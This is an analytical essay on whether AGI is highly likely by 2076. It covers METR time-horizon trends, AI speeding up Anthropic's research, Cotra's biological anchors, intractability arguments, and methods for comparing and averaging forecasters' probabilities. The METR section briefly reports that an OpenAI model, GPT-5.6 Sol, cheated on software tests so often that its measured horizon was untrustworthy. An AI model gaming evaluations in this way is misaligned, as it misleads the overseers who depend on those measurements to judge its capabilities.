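Most of the evidence for an earlier date concerns today's method of training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. But AGI could arrive by 2076 even if this method fails. In 1976, AI researchers mostly wrote rules by hand. Since then they have moved to programs that learn statistical patterns, then to deep neural networks, and then to language models that learn from a large share of the text on the internet. The next fifty years could bring several more changes of that size.

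Let *p* be the probability that today's methods, with improvements, produce AGI by 2076. Let *q* be the probability that some other method does so by then if today's methods fail.

P(AGI by 2076) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Someone who puts *p* at 60% and *q* at 75% gets a total of 90%. If *q* is only 41%, which is what Laplace's rule gives for the next fifty years of research, *p* has to be about 83% to reach the same total. One could put *q* higher than 41% because people looking for a new method in the 2040s would have far more computing power than any earlier generation, and probably better AI assistants. But *q* only matters if the methods that look best today have failed, which would suggest that AGI is harder than it now seems.

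Money is not a constraint at the moment, because AI companies' revenue is growing quickly and pays for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

### How long a task can AI complete?

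The best-known measure of rising capability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

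Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

In the table below, the values for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026). Those for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its current values for the earlier models may differ a little.

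| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test, because METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024.

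The last rows are much less certain than the first. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated so often that its measured horizon is either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

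These problems arise because the test has few tasks left that the models can't do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 critique of such measures, reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours. That is a quarter of its 16-hour 50% horizon, which makes β about 1. With that slope, GPT-4 would have completed fewer than 1% of eight-hour tasks in 2023, while Mythos Preview would complete about two-thirds of them. If the same curve held for very high success rates, Mythos Preview would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR has too few short tasks to check this estimate, but it suggests that a model with a 16-hour horizon is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

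The exact pace of growth hardly matters for the 50-year claim. Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a working year, requires seven doublings. Those would take less than four years at the slow pace of 196 days each, and 35 years even at five years each. The pace matters a lot for a forecast for 2036, but a forecast for 2076 depends mainly on whether growth continues at all and whether AI that succeeds at these tasks will also succeed at other work.

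### From tests to open-ended work

METR gives several reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon couldn't do every eight-hour job. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people and have no agreed measure of success. METR compares the models with people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. AI models also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

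METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which would take between five and six years at the slower pace. Anyone who cites uneven performance against the 50-year claim therefore also has to argue that AI is barely improving at some essential kind of work, or will stop improving at it well short of human level.

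Naam comes closest to providing evidence for this. He uses OpenAI's and Google's published figures on AI's success at internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous requests. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. The AI forecasters he criticizes had expected some gap, perhaps tenfold, because an expert in a field works faster than the people METR timed.

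A 41-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so by itself it would delay the trend by about three years. Naam also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is more damaging because it means the gap was widening. It is good evidence against AGI in the next few years. But it covers only a few months at one company, and someone who doubts AGI by 2076 would have to show that slow growth on real work will persist for decades.

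### AI that helps to build AI

AI that speeds up AI research would raise both *p* and *q*, because it could improve today's methods or help people find new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for this in its safety policy, set at roughly the point where AI's help doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, in August 2026, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this point.

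METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and came to a different view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers the following months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR estimated a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration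 to AI.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

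Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds. Capabilities improve through both better software and more computation. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If computation still contributes one, software must contribute three to double the total to four, so software progress must triple. If software normally contributes two units out of three, it must contribute five to double the total to six, so software progress must be 2.5 times as fast.

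Better software requires both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output varies with the square root of their product, then researchers must get *s*² times as much done to make software progress *s* times as fast. Cotra takes *s* to be between 2 and 3, so AI must speed up researchers' work by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. She writes that if the improved AI speeds up research further, and so on, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

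Her figure of 10 depends on the doubling it starts from. If half the acceleration had come from something other than AI, the same reasoning would give a much smaller speed-up. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did report being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

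A public experiment gave a more modest result. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gain, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Both findings can be right, because these models are weaker than the unreleased ones that Anthropic's researchers use, and they started after the easy improvements had already been made.

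The November assessment still surprised well-informed people. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The assessment mainly supports the 10-year claim, where a doubled pace brings everything much closer. It also gives the 50-year claim some support, because it makes progress less likely to stall when human researchers run out of easy ideas. But at most one year of doubled progress at one company is weak evidence for a forecast about the 2060s.

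### Biological anchors

Trends in test scores have no obvious point at which AI would count as AGI. Cotra's 2020 report tried to supply one by comparing AI with the brain. Her method had three steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. One anchor (her word for such a guess) used the computation that a human brain performs, and versions of it differed in how far ahead the system must plan, from seconds to years. Another used all the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.
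2. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year. This depends on spending, on the price of chips, and on algorithmic progress, which allows the same computation to achieve more. The combined quantity is effective computation.
3. Find the year in which the second quantity reaches the first. Since there is a spread of anchors, the result is a spread of dates.

If effective computation grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

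log(computation needed / computation available) / log *g*

The largest AI model of 2020, GPT-3, used about 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation, and effective computation grows 3.6 times a year, training runs would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7 times a year, they would reach it in just under 12 years, in 2032.

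Karnofsky summarized the published distribution as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 64% by 2076, so the most influential forecast of its time did not support "highly likely" either.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, focuses on the two growth rates in the example. Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies training their models for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%.

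Cotra had taken that rate mainly from one paper, which measured how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program and implied improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't work on it directly. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the possible improvements have already been made. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

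In 2023, Davidson published an updated model that allowed AI to speed up research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030. Cotra's original model had given less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical median. The analyst Marius Hobbhahn had complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated important quantities, such as algorithmic progress, as single numbers instead of distributions.

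Astral Codex Ten considers the method largely successful because correcting one or two numbers would have produced today's forecasts. That is fair for the second step, estimating how fast effective computation grows, because we now know how fast it has grown. But nobody can yet check the first step, estimating how much computation AGI needs. The retrospective's evidence for that estimate is that the anchors fit how far AI feels from human level, which is much weaker than a measurement.

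An error in the first step matters less over fifty years. If AGI needs a million times more computation than the anchors suggest, growth at 10.7-fold a year makes up the difference in about six years. That delay would probably make a forecast for 2036 wrong but not a forecast for 2076, as long as growth continues and more computation is what AGI requires. The strongest objections are that one of these two conditions is false.

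### When growth in spending slows

The present rate of growth can't continue for long. If the leading AI companies earned $100 billion a year and their revenue grew eightfold annually, that revenue would exceed the output of the whole world economy in about three and a half years. Spending on AI can outpace revenue for a while if investors are patient, but its growth has to slow too, quite possibly around 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, predicts a slowdown even earlier, in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently moved much of their computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They can't repeat that shift once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

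This argument assumes that progress depends on inputs growing as quickly as they do now. That may well be true for the 10-year claim, but over fifty years much slower growth is enough. A millionfold increase in effective computation by 2076 requires growth of only 32% a year, and a trillionfold increase requires 74%, compared with a recent rate of 970%. Even if spending stopped growing, cheaper chips and better algorithms could plausibly produce 32% annual growth.

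This reply has two weaknesses. Researchers discover better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a shortage of computation would slow algorithmic progress too. The calculation also assumes that a millionfold or trillionfold increase would be enough. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

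A slowdown would also change how a forecast spreads probability across the fifty years. If the late 2020s bring an unusual burst of spending, the yearly chance of AGI may peak then and fall afterwards. A forecaster who expects this should give the 2050s a lower yearly chance than the late 2020s.

### Missing ideas

AGI may need something that no amount of computation will provide, such as a way for a system to keep learning from experience as people do. The 2022 LessWrong essay made a similar argument and added that nobody can predict when an insight will come. That is true, but we can still estimate how much a given number of missing ideas would delay AGI. The table gives the chance that enough of these ideas have arrived, assuming they come at random, one every 15 years on average.

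| Ideas needed | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 96% |
| 2 | 14% | 85% |
| 3 | 3% | 65% |

The 15-year average is invented, and anyone who thinks 40 more realistic will get lower numbers, but the pattern is the same. A few missing ideas make AGI within 10 years very unlikely, while the probability of AGI within 50 years stays above 90% with one missing idea, falls a little short of that with two and falls well short with three. So a sceptic of the 50-year claim who shows that current systems lack something still needs to argue that there are at least two gaps, or that a single one is unusually hard to fill.

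Yudkowsky replied to forecasts of AGI in the 2050s that if existing methods were going to take that long, people would probably find a better method first. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has so far kept improving without such a change. This supports a high *p* but provides little evidence about *q*, since nobody has yet had to look for a replacement.

Well-known sceptics mostly doubt *p*, or doubt that AGI is close. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. People quote this as a sceptical view, and it is sceptical compared with forecasts of AGI by 2027, but Karpathy is still clearly among those who believe the 50-year claim.

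Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that reaching it would take at least a decade and probably much more. He is trying to build it by another method, which suggests he thinks it is possible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wants a different method, one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Both positions are compatible with the 50-year claim, but neither man has endorsed a 90% probability that AGI will arrive in that time.

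The roboticist Rodney Brooks does reject it. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, he gave 2200 as the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of having arrived. If the probability follows the curve behind the rule of succession, a median wait of 174 years from now implies about a 22% chance by 2076. His statement is the oldest of the four and predates the rise of large language models.

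### Arguments that AGI is intractable or impossible

A few academics argue that creating AI with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a peer-reviewed article by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims to prove this and describes any systems that engineers build in the short run as decoys at best. The proof, if correct, would defeat both the 10-year and the 50-year forecasts.

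The article assumes generous conditions, in which engineers can collect as many examples as they like of situations and the ways people behave in them. They must then use these examples to find a program that behaves appropriately in new situations. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those that suit situation *s*, random guessing succeeds with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The program only has to do better than this by a small margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the size of the situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. The engineers' method doesn't have to find such a program every time. The article then shows that anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also efficiently solve another that computer scientists already regard as intractable.

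The proof assumes that human behaviour can be as hard to learn as the worst cases the mathematics allows. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), a published reply, objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Real behaviour is highly structured, because people have similar bodies, languages and goals. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that arise in practice. For example, companies routinely solve large scheduling problems of a kind that is intractable in the worst case.

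Present systems also give some evidence against the premise. Language models respond appropriately far more often than random guessing would across a huge range of situations, although the theorem rules out an efficient general method for achieving even a tiny advantage. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that this range is still much narrower than the one people handle, and that the systems only imitate understanding. But AGI as defined here requires work as good as people's, which a system could do without thinking as people do. The theorem also doesn't give a size at which learning becomes impractical, so it can't show that the limit lies below human level.

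In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible. They regard human intelligence as the product of a complex system, the brain and body constantly interacting with their surroundings. They say that no mathematics can model such a system accurately enough to run it on a computer, so no computer can have general intelligence.

This argument assumes that such a model is impossible and that a machine must contain one to match human performance. The second assumption is much easier to doubt. Alan Turing answered a similar objection in 1950, that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. He imagined a digital computer imitating a continuous machine that calculates π with small errors. The computer can't predict the machine's exact answer, but it can choose at random among values close to 3.14, in suitable proportions,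 and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Similarly, today's models complete programming tasks that take people hours, although nobody has an accurate mathematical model of a programmer's brain.

Both arguments look weak after these replies, but even a small chance that AGI is impossible matters to someone who claims a 90% chance of AGI by 2076. With a 5% chance of impossibility, they need to be almost 95% sure that AGI will arrive by then if it is possible. Davidson's prior includes a 10% chance of impossibility, and anyone who keeps that figure can reach 90% only by being certain that AGI will arrive by 2076 if it is possible. So a person who calls AGI within 50 years highly likely has to believe that progress since 2021 has made impossibility considerably less probable than Davidson allowed.

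## How to compare two forecasters' probabilities

Forecasters often give only a median year, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree about AGI within 50 years. Suppose forecaster A's median is 6 years from now and forecaster C's is 40. Both medians fall within 50 years, so both forecasters give AGI by then a probability of more than 50%, even though C can sound as if they reject the claim.

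To see how far apart they are, suppose both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is *m* years,

P(AGI within *t* years) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / σ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and σ sets how widely the forecaster spreads the probability. About two-thirds of that probability lies between *m* divided by *e*^σ and *m* multiplied by *e*^σ. That range is 2 to 18 years for A if σ is 1.1, and 12 to 133 years for C if σ is 1.2.

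The spread can matter as much as the median. A third forecaster, B, has the same 40-year median as C but a σ of only 0.4. C gives AGI a 1 in 8 chance of arriving within ten years, and B gives it about 1 in 3,800.

### Points and odds

The simplest fair comparison is between cumulative probabilities at a fixed date.

| | A | C | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 67.9% | 12.4% | 55.5 points | 15 |
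| Within 50 years | 97.3% | 57.4% | 39.9 points | 27 |

The last column shows A's odds divided by C's. At ten years, A's odds are about 2.1 to 1 and C's are about 0.14 to 1, so the ratio is 15. At fifty years, they are 36 to 1 and 1.35 to 1, a ratio of 27. The ratio grows between the two dates even though the gap in percentage points shrinks.

Both measures are correct, but they have different uses. The gap in points matters to someone deciding whether to fund a project that will only be useful if AGI arrives. If the project would be worth $100 million with AGI by 2076 and nothing without it, A values it at about $40 million more than C does. The odds ratio is the Bayes factor C would need to reach A's probability. It is larger at fifty years because A gives under 3% to AGI not arriving by then, while C gives it 43%. To agree with A, C would have to rule out nearly all the ways AGI could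 take longer than fifty years.

### Hazard rates and overlap

The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. A's rate peaks at about 12.5% in the third and fourth years, then falls to 9% in the eleventh and 4% in the fifty-first. It falls because, if AGI hasn't arrived after several decades, whatever made A expect it soon was probably wrong. C's rate starts at 0.1%, climbs to about 2%, and is still 1.5% in the fifty-first year. A's rate is therefore about five times C's in the eleventh year, but less than three times C's in the fifty-first.

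These rates also imply that if AGI has not arrived after the first decade, A would give the 50-year claim a 92% chance of coming true in the remaining forty years, and C would give it 51%.

We can also compare them by drawing both distributions on one graph and measuring the area that lies under both curves. Identical forecasts overlap by 100%, and forecasts with no dates in common by 0%. The curves of A and C cross at about 16 years. A puts 19% of the probability after that point and C puts 22% before it, so they overlap by about 41%, even though C's median is nearly seven times A's. If AGI arrived in 16 years, we would learn almost nothing about which of them was the better forecaster, because both gave that date about the same probability.

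### How soon could we tell who is right?

C assigns a probability of 87.6% to ten years passing without AGI, and A assigns 32.1%. That outcome would favour C by a factor of only about 2.7, so someone who began by thinking A and C equally likely to be right would then think C 73% likely to be right. If AGI arrives within ten years, that would favour A by a factor of 5.5.

The logarithmic score turns these factors into points by giving each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of one point, or one bit, means the leader gave the outcome twice the probability the other forecaster did. If AGI arrives within ten years, A leads by 2.45 bits, and if it doesn't, C leads by 1.45 bits. If A's distribution is correct, A's expected lead is (0.679 × 2.45) − (0.321 × 1.45), or about 1.2 bits.

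| Question | Expected lead for A if A is right | Expected lead for C if C is right |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 10 years? | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits |
| AGI within 50 years? | 0.6 bits | 1.3 bits |
| In which year will AGI arrive? | 1.8 bits | 2.2 bits |

The odds ratio is larger at fifty years, but the ten-year question separates the two forecasters about as well and resolves forty years earlier. An expected lead of about one bit is still small, so the first decade will probably not settle the argument, even if one of them is exactly right.

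### Three forecasters in 2023

Real forecasters rarely provide a formula. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Habryka asked three of them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40. They also drew their distributions, but Habryka warns that the graphs are very rough, especially at the ends, so they aren't a reliable source for 50-year probabilities.

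Erdil gave a one-third chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance that it would take more than 175. If he was counting from 2023, interpolating between his median and the 75-year figure gives about 55% within 50 years. That is close to C's 57%, although C puts only 11% on waits of more than 175 years, compared with Erdil's 20%. Cotra put 15% on a world at least as slow as the one Erdil described as his median. If that means a wait of 40 years or more, she gave at least 85% to the 50-year claim. At 85%, her odds would be nearly five times Erdil's, a wider gap than the percentages suggest.

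Cotra put 25% on Kokotajlo's median world or something faster, to which he by definition gave 50%. She said this difference was literally one bit of evidence, which one of them had seen and the other hadn't, and that it is hard to argue about a single bit. One bit is how much their logarithmic scores would differ if that world or a faster one came about. To move from 25% to 50%, she would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, which is about 1.6 bits. Her point still holds, because a factor of 3 could come from one or two considerations that neither of them could easily put into words.

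Kokotajlo then sketched a six-stage scenario ending with superintelligence in late 2026, and all three gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 after each stage.

| Point in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| After stage 4: millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
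| After stage 5: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The first four stages multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by nearly 7. They would have read the evidence in much the same way, and most of their disagreement was there before it arrived. In percentage points, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 to 60 over those stages, which could wrongly suggest that Erdil was refusing to learn from the evidence. Erdil's estimate jumps at stage 5 because he took the description to mean that AI could run the whole company, which he would already call AGI. If it could only do the research, he said, he would raise his estimate a little or not at all.

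### Short medians and long tails

By March 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting a different event, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and there is about a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo just said "four years", nearly everyone would hear "between three and five".

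Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next and 13% to the one after that, which leaves 24% for dates after January 2037. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 15% a year from 2029 to 2033, 10% from 2033 to 2037, and 6% from 2037 until the early 2050s. Kokotajlo's forecast is therefore much like A's, with a rate that peaks early and then falls. He gives the 50-year claim more than 90%.

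A few years earlier he had not. He was one of a dozen people who reviewed a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, on whether AI that seeks power could cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's median was already 2030, yet he gave only 77% to Carlsmith's premise about timelines, which covered dates up to 2070. Together, those figures imply that if AI had not arrived by 2030, it had only a 54% chance of arriving in the following forty years. He had explained his reasoning in 2020, when a reader asked why his forecast fell so steeply after 2040. He said that by then research might have stagnated, or a world war might have derailed everything. The two forecasts are not about quite the same event, so we can't measure exactly how much his view changed, but his median was 2030 both times.

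Ord's own forecast has a much later median, 2038, but still implies that arrival within fifty years is likely. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives the lasting disagreement among experts as a reason for such a wide range. He is forecasting transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology.

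Ord doesn't give a figure for 50 years, but we can estimate one from the two he does give: 50% within 12 years and 90% within 100. A straight line between those points gives 67%, which is too low if the yearly probability falls over time, as it does on his graph. Interpolating on the logarithm of the number of years gives 77%, and fitting a lognormal curve to the same points gives 81%. So Ord probably puts the chance at roughly 80%. He could truthfully say both that he has little idea when transformative AI will come and that it will probably come within the working life of a person who is now 20. His forecast falls short of "highly likely" mainly because he leaves 10% for dates more than a century away.

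### Carlsmith and his reviewers

Carlsmith's report and its reviews allow a direct comparison because they give probabilities for the same premise and date. The premise is that by 2070, about fifty years after he wrote, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands its own position in the world, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. This is a lower threshold than AGI in some ways, since the AI doesn't need to match people at everything.

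Carlsmith gave 65%, or odds of 1.9 to 1, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave 85%, or 5.7 to 1. Their odds differ by a factor of 3, as do Cotra's and Kokotajlo's on Kokotajlo's median world. The philosopher David Wallace gave 10%, so his odds differ from Soares's by a factor of 51. The median of the twelve reviewers was 70%, and only two of them, both anonymous, gave 90% or more.

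The factor of 3 had little effect on the conclusion Carlsmith cared about, which was the overall risk of catastrophe by 2070. He put that risk at 5%, and Soares put it above 77%. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% for the timeline and kept all his other estimates, his 5% would have risen to only about 6.5%. Nearly all their disagreement was about what happens after such AI exists.

### Mistakes in drawing the curve

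These comparisons work only if the curve represents what the forecaster believes. In a 2020 LessWrong thread, readers entered probabilities for ranges of years into an online tool, which then drew their distributions. The average distribution, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047.

Several participants corrected mistakes in their curves after someone pointed them out. One meant to put 30% on humanity agreeing not to build AGI until it was safe, but entered a good part of it under 2080–2100 instead of "after 2100". A reader took the resulting hump for a long AI winter followed by a breakthrough. Another participant's curve implied that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2080, it probably never would. A reader noticed this and suspected that the participant had used too few ranges. A third person thought AGI might well be impossible, but put no probability on "after 2100" until a friend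 told him that "never" belonged there.

That last mistake inflates forecasts for the 50-year claim. If someone believes AGI has a 40% chance of never arriving but leaves out "never", the tool will spread all the probability over the years up to 2100, and the forecast for 2076 will be far too high.

A forecaster can catch many of these mistakes by converting cumulative probabilities into yearly ones. A commenter did this with the new figures Cotra published in 2022 and found something odd.

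| Period | Probability added | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | 2 to 3 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 |

Nobody had offered a reason why AGI should be less likely in the late 2020s than in the years on either side. Moving the 10% mark from 2026 to about 2028, or lowering the figure for 2026 to 5%, would remove the dip. Cotra agreed that her 2026 figure looked a bit high. She attributed the drop after 2040 to slower growth in spending. The commenter accepted this reason but thought the drop was too sudden, because nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040.

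Rewording a question can reveal as much about a forecast as checking its arithmetic. One participant in the 2020 thread felt that AI better than humans at any task was very far away, but that AI better than humans at any game was much closer. He then realised that a game is a task with clear rules. Without noticing, he had based his long timeline mostly on the difficulty of telling a machine what we want.

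### Averaging forecasts

Someone who trusts A and C equally can get a single figure by averaging their probabilities, which gives 40% within ten years and 77% within fifty. The other common method is to average the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. At fifty years, the square root of 36.1 × 1.35 is about 7, and odds of 7 to 1 are a probability of 87%. At ten years, this method gives 35%.

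Averaging log odds gives more weight to a forecaster who is nearly certain than averaging probabilities does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as an advantage, since an expert who gives something a very low probability may have good grounds for ruling it out. It also reports that averaging log odds typically does better than simple averaging on real data. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, averaging probabilities can produce an underconfident forecast when the forecasters disagree, because the average spreads out to cover all their forecasts.

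We can see this by combining the whole distributions of A and C. Both methods put the median at 14 or 15 years. But the simple average doesn't reach 90% until about 112 years from now, while the logarithmic method reaches it after 62. (Combining the whole curves logarithmically gives 86% at fifty years rather than 87%, because the answer depends slightly on how we divide up the possible outcomes.)

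*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, using the example of a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The strongest argument for the simple average applies when one expert is right and we don't know which. Suppose one surveyor says there is an even chance that a house will collapse tonight, and another says the chance is one in ten trillion. Averaging the log odds gives about 1 in 3 million, a risk we might ignore. But if there is a 50% chance that the first surveyor is right, the true risk is about 25%.

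The choice therefore depends on why A and C disagree. If A assumes that today's methods will lead to AGI and C assumes that they won't, at most one of them can be right, and the simple average is better. If both have considered all the arguments but weighed them differently, there is a good case for averaging log odds. In this example, the choice changes the 50-year probability by ten percentage points, but both methods give a result below 90%.

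When one forecaster is nearly certain, an average of log odds can depend heavily on the exact probability they give. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers included an anonymous one who answered "more than 99%". If we count that answer as 99%, the reviewers' simple average is 63% and their log-odds average is 68%. If the reviewer meant 99.99%, the simple average hardly changes, but the log-odds average rises to 76%.

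### Choosing the date to compare

The best date for comparing forecasts depends on the decision they are meant to inform. A government setting pension rules for people now in their twenties needs the 50-year probability. Someone deciding whether to write a book about AI policy needs the probability for a much earlier date. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. Using A's forecast, it would keep 57%, and using C's, 96%. All three might still write the book if it were twice as good as anything else they could do.

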